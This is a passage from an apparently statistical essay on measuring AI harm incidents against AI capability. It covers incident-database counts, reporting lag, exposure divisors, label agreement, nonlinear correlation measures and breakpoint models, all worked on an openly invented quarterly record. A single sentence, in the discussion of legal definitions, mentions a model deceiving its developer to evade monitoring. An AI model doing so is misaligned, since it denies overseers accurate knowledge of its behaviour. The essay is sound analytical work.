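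Automatic collection doesn't depend on a few editors, but it introduces other errors. Li and colleagues left the OECD monitor out of their study because nobody reviewed its entries by hand and its definition was broader. Its dates also need checking. In early October 2026, its roughly 19,565 incidents and hazards included one dated 2 December 2026.

Developers' threat reports cover misuse that journalists could not see. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. But a developer can report only what it detects and chooses to publish, and it cannot watch people who run an open model on their own computers. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

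Adding the sources together would count some cases twice. For instance, one entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Google's allegation that a criminal group used Gemini to build phishing sites. Keeping a separate series for each source and checking whether the series change direction at about the same time is safer.

### The yearly counts and their biases

The yearly counts given earlier, 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, come from the AI Incident Database. The 2024 and 2025 counts appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and *The Watchtower Imperative* takes the 2023 count from the 2025 edition. The counts look different on linear and logarithmic scales, but before using either, the analyst has to know how complete the counts are.

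No comparable total exists for 2026 yet. Atherton reports that editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 and, in an earlier roundup, 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. Judging by the incident numbers, they added another 109 in the months between. That makes 365 in nine months, slightly more than the count for all of 2025. However, this total is based on when editors created the entries, and many of the events happened earlier.

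Atherton's list shows how much earlier. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, all of which editors added between May and July 2026, only about a third happened in those months:

| When the incident happened | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 10 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| May to July 2026 | 41 |
| No date given | 3 |

The 37 incidents from 2025 equal about a tenth of the 362 that Stanford had published for that year in April. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that counts for past years keep changing as editors add incidents. Both Stanford editions give the same figure for 2024, which suggests that its researchers counted each year once, in the following spring, and didn't update the count. If so, the three totals are incomplete to a similar degree, and comparing them gives a roughly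 fair measure of growth. A new count of all three years would be more complete for the older ones, because editors have had longer to add incidents to them.

To correct for the reporting lag, an analyst can estimate $F(d)$, the share of incidents that editors enter within $d$ months of the event, and then calculate

$$\text{corrected count} = \frac{\text{incidents entered so far}}{F(d)}$$

If editors usually enter 40% of a quarter's incidents within three months of its end, 60 entries at that point give an estimated total of 150. The correction is least certain for the newest quarters, because dividing by a small $F(d)$, the share of incidents entered so far, magnifies any error. A recent threshold would appear in those same quarters.

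Estimating $F(d)$ requires the date each event was entered in the database as well as the date it happened. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* has a "Reporting Lag" chart, but it shows the time from an event to the first news report, and an editor may not add the case until much later. For example, the May-to-July batch includes an arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Comparing saved copies of the database from different months would show how quickly editors have filled in each quarter.

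Editors' choices also affect the counts. After reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage and worked backwards through older cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. By one account, a single person has compiled about half of the reports in the database. If that person compiled 50% more reports, the total would rise by about 25% with no change in harm.

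Incomplete data collection can also create a bend. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the database's drop in reports in 2022 to limits in data collection, not to a fall in incidents. An undercount in 2022 would make the rise in 2023 look steeper. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an analyst could easily mistake the recovery in data collection for an effect of the new technology.

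The definition of an incident can change partway through a record. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database originally defined incidents as events in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". The current wording requires only an allegation and an implicated system. New laws add other definitions: the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires actual harm, while California's "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed. If a database began to include reports filed under these laws, its count could jump in the month the filings started.

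### Dividing by exposure

Even a complete count would still need dividing by exposure. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Used as a deliberately crude divisor for the whole database, these figures turn a rising count into a falling rate:

| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 149 | 362 | 2.4 times as many |
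| Weekly ChatGPT users | 100 million | 800 million | 8 times as many |
| Incidents per million weekly users | 1.49 | 0.45 | Down 70% |

The count supports a rising harm rate only if the relevant use of AI grew less than 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. This comparison is useful even without exact usage figures, because it shows how wrong an estimate of that growth would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

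But the 70% fall is not a reliable measure of how the danger of AI has changed. The number of ChatGPT users doesn't affect how often a robotaxi hits a cyclist or a police department relies on a false facial recognition match. Only ten of the 122 incidents in the table of dates have ChatGPT in their titles. Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents they studied harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfake images.

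Each harm count needs to be divided by the amount of activity that could cause the harm. Robotaxi collisions can be divided by miles driven, and harmful chatbot answers by the number of conversations on the same subject. Broad adoption figures are less suitable. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of the Stanford index, 53% of the population and 88% of surveyed firms have adopted generative AI. These shares can't pass 100%, even if each person and firm uses AI ten times as much, so dividing by them will eventually make the harm rate look too high.

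The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more media attention. This share is a rough check on whether incident counts are growing merely because journalists write more about AI. It isn't a harm rate, because a surge of articles about AI companies' finances would lower it even if harm stayed the same.

For misuse of a particular product, the developer is best placed to supply both the number of cases and the denominator needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure has a denominator but measures distress rather than misuse, while a report of a single intercepted attack has no denominator. To measure misuse, outsiders need to know how many conversations or accounts a developer examined, how it chose them, and in how many it confirmed misuse. The total number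 of banned accounts isn't enough, because it rises when the developer searches harder. If the developer checked a random sample of conversations every quarter by the same method, outsiders could compare the rate of misuse over time.

### When both series share a divisor

Dividing harm by exposure can create a false correlation if the capability measure uses the same exposure figure. Suppose an analyst measures capability as tasks that AI agents complete per user, and harm as incidents per user. Overestimating the number of users makes both ratios too low, so errors in the user count make the ratios move together even if tasks and incidents are unrelated. The statistician Karl Pearson described this problem in the 1890s and called it spurious correlation.

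The size of the effect is easiest to see in logarithms. Let $T$ be tasks, $N$ incidents and $U$ users, with all three independent of one another. The two ratios become $\log T - \log U$ and $\log N - \log U$. The only thing they share is $\log U$, so their covariance is its variance, and

$$r = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_U^2)(\sigma_N^2+\sigma_U^2)}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that quantity's logarithm. If all three vary equally, *r* is 0.5. If the variance for users is four times each of the others, *r* is 0.8. A user base that grows eightfold in two years can easily produce a correlation of that size.

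The shared figure is harder to spot when the analyst weights capability by use. Suppose the capability series is the average score of all models in use, weighted by sessions, and the harm rate is incidents divided by total sessions. If the usage data miss many sessions on older models, both series will be too high, because those models get too little weight in the average and incidents are divided by too few sessions.

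Dividing only the harm series by exposure can also mislead. Suppose a database's editors only have time to enter 100 incidents a quarter, however many occur, and better models attract more users. The harm rate will fall as capability rises because the incident count stays fixed while the number of users grows. Plotting the count and the exposure separately first makes this easier to notice. Repeating the analysis with an exposure estimate from a different source helps catch errors in the divisor.

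### How reliable the labels are

Building separate series for accidents, misuse or severe harm requires labeling each incident. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of these labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers before the reviewers discussed them.

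For severity, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one reviewer chose level $i$ and the other chose level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which is "fair" on a standard scale, and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, one for each of ten types of harm in each of ten incidents. Ratings of the same incident are likely to be related, so they provide less information than 100 independent ratings would. The figure for EU risk level is based on only ten ratings.

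The pilot also compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, but that level was low. On EU risk level, four models did worse than chance. After the researchers revised the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on every classification. However, they developed the revisions on the same ten incidents, so the model may perform worse on new ones.

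A quadratic weighted kappa behaves much like the reliability in the formula for measurement error. With perfectly measured capability and a severity reliability of 0.31, the multiplier is $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56. A true correlation of 0.60 between capability and the severity of individual incidents would then appear as 0.33. Averaging many incidents in each quarter cancels some of the random error but does not remove a tendency to rate one kind of incident too harshly.

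Wrong labels can also change the shape of a series. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in five failures in the invented record as misuse, and one in five cases of misuse as failures. The correlation between misuse and capability drops from 0.69 to 0.59. The nine quarters that had no misuse now show it declining from 2.4 to 0.8, because failures were falling over that period and a fifth of them are counted as misuse. If the classifier mislabels two in five each way, the correlation drops to 0.33.

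People labeling incidents may agree more on the type of harm than on its severity. Jiao and colleagues had two people label their incidents about children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. Researchers conventionally want an alpha above 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

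The MIT researchers plan to relabel the whole database with an updated model and new instructions, which keeps the labels consistent across years. Using the new model and instructions only for new reports could create a jump in the series on the day of the switch.

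## Plots and measures that show the shape

An analyst who has built the two series should plot them before computing anything. The invented 12-quarter record, whose *r* is 0.04, is a good test of each plot and measure because the reader already knows its shape.

### Joining the points in time order

The basic plot has capability on the horizontal axis, the harm rate on the vertical axis, and one point per quarter, with a line joining the points in date order. For the invented record, the line falls until the ninth point and then climbs steeply through the last three.

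The joining line also helps separate the effect of new models from other changes. If the capability series follows the best available model, it never falls, so the line moves right when a better model appears and straight up or down in a quarter without one. A long vertical stretch means harm changed while the best model stayed the same. People may still have been finding uses for that model, but the analyst should also check for growth in use or a change in reporting.

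These vertical stretches depend on how the analyst fills the gaps between releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes two methods. One carries the best score forward until a better model appears, which keeps the stretches. The other draws a straight line between successive record-setting models, which removes the stretches but gives some quarters a capability score that no released model had.

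Points from a cross-model comparison have no natural order, so joining them with a line is misleading. Coloring the points by developer is more useful, because it shows whether a trend across all models also holds among each developer's own models.

The plot should also show each point's uncertainty. If incidents occur independently, a count of $N$ typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ by chance. That is 2 for a count of 4 and 10 for a count of 100, so a rise from 4 incidents to 6 could easily be chance. Hollow points can mark the latest quarters, whose counts are too low because of the reporting lag.

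### A panel for each kind of harm

The next step is to draw the same plot separately for each kind of harm, with the same capability axis in every panel. For the invented record, this separates the V-shaped total into the straight fall in failures and the late rise in misuse.

A shared vertical scale shows which kind of harm is larger, while separate scales show the shape of the smaller trends. With separate scales, a rise from 1 case to 3 can look as large as a rise from 100 to 300, so the numbers on each axis need to be easy to read.

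Splitting the data makes each trend noisier. If a database has 60 incidents a quarter and the analyst divides them among 12 kinds of harm, each panel has about 5 a quarter, and chance alone moves a count of 5 by about 45%. Adding panels also makes a false bend more likely. If each of 12 independent panels has a 5% chance of showing a convincing bend by accident, the chance that at least one does is 46%. The analyst should therefore choose a few categories for a stated reason, such as separating accidents from misuse, before looking at the panels.

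### A local smoother

A smoother draws a curve through scattered points without assuming a shape for the whole record. LOESS, a common one, fits a separate straight line around each capability level:

1. Choose a capability level and take the points nearest to it. The number of points is the window.
2. Give each point a weight that falls with its distance $d$ from that level. The usual weight is $(1-(d/h)^3)^3$, where $h$ is the distance to the farthest point in the window.
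3. Fit a straight line that gives closer points more influence, and record its height at the chosen level.
4. Move to the next level and repeat, then join the recorded heights.

A LOESS window that is too wide can hide a bend. The table shows two fits to the invented record, one with five points in each window and one with all 12.

| | Quarter 7 | Quarter 9 | Quarter 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm rate | 6 | 4 | 18 |
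| LOESS, 5-point window | 6.0 | 4.9 | 17.6 |
| LOESS, 12-point window | 7.0 | 8.8 | 12.0 |

The five-point curve turns in quarter 9, as the data do. The 12-point curve turns two quarters too early and shows harm ending about where it began, although harm rose by half. Any LOESS curve smooths a clean jump into a slope, so it can't show whether a rise was sudden or merely fast.

A window that is too narrow can create a false bend. Suppose harm is level, but the count in quarter 7 is five too high by chance. The five-point curve then has a bump of 2.1 in that quarter, because the quarter at the center of the window has 43% of the total weight. The 12-point curve has a bump of 0.7. An analyst with few quarters of data may easily mistake the larger bump for a trend.

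The end of the curve is the least reliable part, because the window has points on only one side. The last quarter's own value accounts for 78% of the curve's height there with the five-point window, and still 41% with the 12-point window. That value is also the least complete count, and analysts looking for a recent threshold care most about this end of the curve.

Drawing the curve with two or three different windows is safest. A bend that appears in all of them is worth testing formally, while one that appears only in the narrowest is probably noise.

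### Residuals from a straight line

A residual is the actual value minus the value a fitted line gives. The residuals scatter randomly around zero if a straight line describes the data well, but they form a pattern if the relationship is curved.

For the invented record, the residuals are positive in the first four quarters, negative in the next six, and positive in the last two. They start at 3.2, fall to -5.1 in quarter 9, and end at 8.8. If six positive and six negative signs came in random order, they would form three or fewer unbroken runs only about 1.3% of the time. But a series that drifts slowly also produces long runs, so this figure overstates the evidence for a curved relationship with capability.

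A residual plot is most useful when the bend is slight. Readers can easily overlook a small departure from a strong upward trend, and subtracting the fitted line leaves only that departure. But a kink, an exponential curve, or a fall followed by a rise can each produce residuals that are positive, then negative, then positive, so this pattern shows that the relationship isn't linear but doesn't identify its shape.

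### What the axis scale can change

The yearly incident counts rise from 149 to 233 and then to 362. On a linear axis this looks like acceleration, because the increases are 84 and 129. On a logarithmic axis, where equal percentage changes have equal height, the three counts lie almost exactly on a straight line, because the increases are 56% and 55%. Both plots are correct, but the linear one shows how many more incidents there were each year, while the logarithmic one shows the percentage growth.

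Putting capability on the horizontal axis changes the shape of the plot again. The best model's score on Epoch's index was 125.8 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 154.7 at the end of 2025.

| Vertical axis | Horizontal axis | Slope, 2023 to 2024 | Slope, 2024 to 2025 | Second slope divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | Year | 84 | 129 | 1.54 |
| Natural log of count | Year | 0.447 | 0.441 | 0.99 |
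| Count | Epoch index | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.16 |
| Natural log of count | Epoch index | 0.026 | 0.037 | 1.39 |

The slope in the last row rises by 39% because the index gained 16.9 points in 2024 and only 12.0 in 2025, while the log count grew by almost the same amount in both years. The bend comes from the choice of horizontal axis, but an analyst could misread it as incidents becoming more sensitive to capability. Epoch AI found that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance. The first came out in 2024, which may be why the index gained so much that year.

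The curve can also bend the other way. The same incidents would seem to be leveling off if they were plotted against a capability measure that quadrupled every year, from 1 to 4 to 16, because the slope of the log counts would fall from 0.149 to 0.037.

Three points cannot establish the shape of the relationship. The two slopes in the last row differ by 0.010, and chance variation alone would give that difference a standard error of 0.011, even if the counts were complete and the incidents independent. The bend would also disappear if a small revision to the index put the score for the end of 2024 at 140.4. A residual plot doesn't help either, because three evenly spaced points that do not lie on a line always leave residuals in the proportions 1, -2 and 1, or the reverse.

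The general rule is that stretching the capability axis can create or remove curvature, but it cannot create or remove a change of direction. Suppose harm is $y=f(x)$ and the analyst replaces capability $x$ with $u=g(x)$, where $g$ always increases. The new slope is

$$\frac{dy}{du} = \frac{f'(x)}{g'(x)}$$

Because $g'(x)$ is positive, the new slope has the same sign as the old one, so harm that fell and then rose still falls and then rises on the new axis. But if harm only rises, the analyst can choose $g=f$, and the plot becomes a straight line. The curve in a relationship that only rises therefore depends on the capability measure as well as on harm.

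A truly flat section of the curve stays flat when the axis is stretched, because a slope of zero divided by any positive number is still zero. A sharp kink also stays sharp if the stretching is smooth, because the slopes just before and just after the kink are divided by the same number. But quarterly data have gaps between the points, so an analyst usually can't tell a sharp kink from a quick curve, or a flat section from a very shallow rise.

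The rule covers any rescaling that keeps values in the same order, including a logarithmic axis for harm. It does not cover dividing harm by exposure, which changes each point by a different factor. This is how the yearly incident count could rise while the rate per ChatGPT user fell.

A logarithmic axis cannot show zeros, because zero has no logarithm. In the panel for misuse, the nine quarters without cases would vanish. The other three quarters, with 3, 10 and 17 cases, would show growth slowing from 3.3-fold to 1.7-fold, so the plot would hide the threshold and make the problem look as if it were easing. Some analysts add a small constant to every count, but the constant then determines how large the jump looks. The log count for misuse rises by 1.4 in quarter 10 if the constant is 1, and by 3.4 if it is 0.1. An ordinary axis is better for a series with many zeros.

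A change in the pace of capability progress can also bend the plot. On three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined, the trend was best described by separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. If incidents kept growing at a steady pace during that change, their slope against any of those three measures would fall to between a half and a third of its earlier value. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, so a plot of the same incidents against it would not bend. Repeating the plot with a second capability measure is an easy way to check for this.

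### Measures that do not assume a straight line

Other coefficients can detect relationships that Pearson's *r* misses. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) explains that Pearson's *r* captures linear relationships, Spearman's coefficient captures monotone ones (those that only rise or only fall), and Chatterjee's coefficient, $\xi$, measures how closely one quantity is a function of the other.

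**Spearman's rank correlation** is *r* computed on ranks, with tied values sharing the average of their positions. Stretching either axis does not change the ranks, so this coefficient avoids the problem of scale, and any relationship that always rises gives exactly 1. It does not help when harm falls and then rises, which is why it is only -0.16 for the invented record.

**Distance correlation**, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*, introduced, compares pairs of quarters. It reflects whether quarters that differ more in capability also tend to differ more in harm. Let $a_{kl}$ be the gap in capability between quarters $k$ and $l$, and $b_{kl}$ the gap in harm. The analyst subtracts the row average and the column average from each gap and adds back the overall average, which gives $A_{kl}$ and $B_{kl}$. The squared coefficient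 is then

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}^2 \, \sum_{k,l} B_{kl}^2}}$$

$R$ runs from 0 to 1, and with unlimited data it is 0 only if the two quantities are independent. For the invented record, $R$ is 0.63.

That value is less impressive than it looks, because small samples push distance correlation upward. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, give an exact formula for the average squared distance covariance, the numerator of $R^2$ divided by $n^2$, over all shufflings of one series. This average equals the mean gap in capability times the mean gap in harm, divided by $n-1$. Applied to the 12 quarters, the formula gives an average $R^2$ of 0.23. The actual value is 0.39, which is much closer to that average than to zero.

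**Chatterjee's $\xi$** is easier to work out by hand. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, starts by arranging the observations in order of capability. If harm depends closely on capability, neighbors in this order should have similar harm, whichever way the curve is heading. Let $r_i$ be the number of quarters with harm no higher than in quarter $i$, and $l_i$ the number with harm no lower. Let $D$ be the total of the steps, up or down, between neighboring values of $r_i$, and let $S$ be the total of $l_i(n-l_i)$ over all $n$ quarters. With ties in harm,

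$$\xi = 1 - \frac{nD}{2S}$$

The invented record has two ties, since harm is 12 in quarters 1 and 11 and 6 in quarters 7 and 10.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| $r_i$ | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| $l_i$ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

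The steps between neighboring values of $r_i$ are 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 7 and 1, which add up to $D = 21$. The products $l_i(12-l_i)$ add up to $S = 286$. So

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{12 \times 21}{2 \times 286} = 0.56$$

Without ties, the coefficient can be at most $(n-2)/(n+1)$, which approaches 1 only in long records. For 12 points the maximum is 0.77, so 0.56 is fairly high.

The value of $\xi$ depends on the order of the two variables. In the invented record, capability determines the harm rate, but a rate of 12 occurs at both capability 1 and capability 11, so the rate does not determine capability. When the variables are swapped, $\xi$ averages only 0.31 over the possible ways of breaking the ties.

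$\xi$ is more likely than rival measures to miss a smooth relationship in a short series, and a quarterly record of harm is likely to be both short and smooth. In simulations with 100 points, Chatterjee found that $\xi$ detected wavy relationships better than rival measures but did worse on smooth ones. He considers this a concern mainly in small samples. Shi, Drton and Han (2020) proved in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* that three older rank coefficients can detect weaker relationships at the same sample size, and they recommend those coefficients for testing independence.

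**Mutual information** measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of observations in each combination of categories, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares for each quantity alone. The result is in bits and is 0 when the two quantities are independent.

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to sort the data into bins, but with 12 points the result depends largely on the choice of bins. Suppose the analyst splits the quarters into the six with the highest harm and the six with the lowest. Mutual information is 0.08 bits with two equal capability bins but 0.67 with three, because harm is high in all of the first four quarters and low in all of the next four. With a separate bin for every quarter, it reaches the maximum of 1 bit, as it would for any data. Mutual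 information is more useful for large sets of individual conversations or agent runs, where each bin can hold hundreds of observations.

The maximal information coefficient is the highest rescaled mutual information found across many grids of bins. Chatterjee shows that it can mislead, using 200 simulated points in two round clusters, one low on both axes and one high on both. The maximal information coefficient was 1.00, although the two variables were independent within each cluster, while $\xi$ was 0.48. A group of weak models with little harm and a group of strong models with much more would look like this, and a reader who saw a coefficient of 1.00 could wrongly conclude that capability determines harm exactly.

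### Why a high value does not show a threshold

The invented record allows a direct comparison, since failures fall in a straight line and only misuse has a threshold.

| Measure | Failures | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | -1.00 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Spearman's coefficient | -1.00 | 0.76 | -0.16 |
| Distance correlation | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Chatterjee's $\xi$ | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

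Both distance correlation and $\xi$ are highest for failures, the series with no threshold. They measure how strongly harm depends on capability, and a linear relationship can be as strong as any other.

A wide gap between these measures and *r* is more informative. For the total, distance correlation is 0.63 while *r* is 0.04, which suggests that the relationship changes direction. But for misuse the two are close, at 0.73 and 0.69, so this comparison would miss a threshold in a relationship that never falls. The analyst has to find such a threshold from the plot or by fitting a model.

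Spearman's coefficient and $\xi$ use only the order of the capability scores. When capability rises every quarter, as it does in the invented record, that order is the same as the order of the dates, so replacing capability with the date would leave both values unchanged. A $\xi$ of 0.56 therefore shows that harm moved fairly smoothly over time, and anything else that changed steadily over those three years could explain it equally well.

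### Permutation tests and trending series

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a coefficient as large as the one observed. The analyst keeps the capability series fixed, shuffles the harm values among the quarters, and computes the coefficient again. After $B$ shuffles, of which $k$ gave a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

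With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value from a permutation test is 0.005. The test works for any coefficient, and Székely and colleagues use it for distance correlation in small samples.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that if harm were unrelated to capability, every ordering of the harm values would be equally likely. Harm data rarely behave this way, because each quarter tends to resemble the one before. In the invented record, nine of the 11 changes from one quarter to the next are no larger than 2. Most shuffled versions have much larger changes. The smooth original therefore looks unusual beside them, whether or not harm is related to capability.

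*On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) cites an example that the statistician Udny Yule published in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English and Welsh marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate, because both declined.

Measures that detect curved relationships have the same problem. Zhu and Xie simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The average distance correlation stayed near 0.5 even with 5,000 observations. At the usual 5% level, a permutation test wrongly found a relationship in 94% of pairs with 100 observations and in all 300 pairs with 500. When they tested the random steps instead of the walks, the error rate was about 5%, as it should be. They did not run the permutation test on records as short as 12 or 15 quarters, where it would probably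 produce fewer false positives, but still too many.

Rank correlations don't solve this either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that with 2,000 observations, the usual test treats a Spearman coefficient beyond ±0.04 as significant, while the correct limit for independent random walks was about ±0.81. That limit assumes the walks have no overall trend. Frontier capability has a strong upward trend, so if harm trends as well, their correlation can be even stronger without any link between them.

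The remedies all have limits. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) divides the test statistic by an estimate of its standard deviation that allows for dependence over time. The permutation test is then valid in long records, but only if the influence of past values fades quickly, which it does not in a random walk. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) uses a similar correction to test whether a series is correlated with its own past.

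Another option is to shift the harm series by some number of quarters, moving values that fall off the end to the beginning. This keeps most neighboring values together. But a record of 12 quarters has only 11 shifts besides the original, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.083. If the series has a trend, each shift also creates a false jump where the original end meets the original beginning.

Analysts can also compare changes instead of levels, to see whether harm rises more in quarters when capability rises more. Zhu and Xie note that this recovers the independent steps in a random walk but addresses a different question from comparing levels. It also requires capability to rise by varying amounts. In the invented record, capability rises by exactly one point every quarter, so the correlation between the changes can't be calculated. In real data, if harm follows a release by several quarters,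 it won't line up with the change in capability unless the analyst allows for the delay.

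## Fitting and testing a threshold

A plot of the harm rate against capability can suggest a threshold, and a fitted model can estimate where it lies and how much harm changes there. Because a search for the best breakpoint will find one in almost any data, the analyst also has to test whether the bend is larger than chance would produce.

### The broken-line model

The broken-line model is the kink from the table of shapes with a noise term, $\varepsilon$, added:

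$$y = a + bx + c(x-\tau)_+ + \varepsilon$$

If the analyst knew the breakpoint, $\tau$, this would be an ordinary regression with two predictors, $x$ and $(x-\tau)_+$. The simplest way to find an unknown $\tau$ is a grid search: try many candidate values, fit the regression for each, and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. For the invented 12-quarter record, the search gives:

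| Candidate breakpoint | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|
| None (straight line) | 167.7 |
| 7 | 57.5 |
| 8 | 30.4 |
| 9 | 5.9 |
| 9.57 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 58.7 |

The best model has slopes of -1 and +6. Its breakpoint, 9.57, is where the line $13-x$ crosses the line $6x-54$. The fit is exact only because the record has no noise.

Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, a paper on software for these models, lists two drawbacks of a grid search. It can be slow with several breakpoints or a lot of data, and it can make the other estimates look too precise, because each regression treats its candidate breakpoint as known. Muggeo (2003), in *Estimating regression models with unknown break‐points*, had already proposed a method that estimates the breakpoint and the slopes together:

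1. Guess a breakpoint, $\tilde\tau$.
2. Fit a regression that allows a change of slope, $c$, and also a gap, $\gamma$, by which the line drops at the guess.
3. Move the guess to $\tilde\tau + \gamma/c$, which is where the two lines cross.
4. Repeat until the gap is close to zero.

The estimate for the invented record moves from a starting guess of 8 to 9.21 and then to 9.57. With noisy data, the procedure can settle on a breakpoint that fits better than nearby values but isn't the best overall, so Muggeo recommends starting from several guesses.

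His example relates the share of babies with Down syndrome to the mother's age, with births grouped by age. The risk was roughly level up to an estimated breakpoint of 31.1 years (standard error 0.7), and then the odds rose by about 30% per year of age. When he required the line to be flat before the breakpoint, the estimate was 31.5 and its standard error fell to 0.55. An analyst with a good reason to expect no harm below a threshold, for example because weaker systems can't do the task at all, can gain precision in the same way.

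### Testing for a change of direction

Researchers often look for a U-shaped relationship by fitting a quadratic, $y = a + bx + cx^2$, and checking whether $c$ differs from zero. For the invented record, the quadratic explains 70% of the variance but puts the turn at quarter 6.4, about three quarters too early. Between quarters 7 and 9, fitted harm rises from 5.6 to 7.4, while actual harm falls from 6 to 4. A quadratic is symmetric about its turn, so it cannot fit a long, slow fall followed by a short, steep rise.

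A quadratic can also show a turn where there is none. Suppose harm falls from 12 to 2 in equal steps over six quarters and then stays at 2 for six more. The fitted quadratic explains 98% of the variance, but it turns at quarter 9.3 and shows harm rising from 1.4 to 2.6 by quarter 12. The quadratic fits this record much better than it fits the one where harm did rise.

*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) argues that quadratics are not a valid test for a U-shape. It found that, in some realistic conditions, the test detects a U-shape every time in a relationship that only rises, such as $y = \log x$. *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains the error with a study of 188 workers who rated how much they used AI and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The study's quadratic implied that creativity peaked at a moderate level of AI use and then declined. But 38% of the workers scored between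 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale for AI use, and fewer than 10% scored 6 or more. Creativity rose steeply among the light users, and to fit that rise the quadratic had to bend down later. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the decline among heavy users disappeared, although the heavy users' data had not changed.

His alternative is to fit one line to the low values of $x$ and another to the high values. The test finds a U-shape only if the slopes have opposite signs and each is statistically significant on its own. For the creativity data, the p-value was 0.81. *Two Lines*, the published paper, emphasises that the test does not assume any particular curve.

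The result depends on where the analyst splits the data. Splitting the invented record at the quadratic's turning point puts three quarters when harm was falling into the second group, which lowers the rising slope from 6 to 2.4 (p = 0.047). In Simonsohn's simulations, this split had the least power of the methods he tried. His own "Robin Hood" procedure moves the split to strengthen the weaker line while weakening the stronger one.

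The two lines must also be allowed not to meet. If they have to join, the data on one side affect the slope on the other, and the test can report false U-shapes. The lines in the broken-line model do meet, because that model is meant to locate a bend. The two-lines test checks only whether the average slope changes sign, so it would not detect the threshold in the misuse series, which is flat and then rises.

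A reader found a false-positive rate of about 20% when one segment was noisier than the other, so Simonsohn added robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary. Incident data need this correction because larger counts usually vary more.

### Models for counts

A straight-line model can predict a negative number of incidents, and it assumes that the noise is the same at every level. Poisson regression avoids both problems. With $N_t$ incidents and exposure $U_t$ in quarter $t$, a Poisson model with a threshold is

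$$\log E[N_t] = \log U_t + a + bx_t + c(x_t-\tau)_+$$

Statisticians call $\log U_t$ an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1, so if use doubles and the harm rate stays the same, the expected count doubles. The other terms describe the harm rate. With $b=-0.1$ and $c=0.5$, each additional point of capability lowers the harm rate by about 10% when capability is below the threshold and raises it by about 49% when capability is above the threshold.

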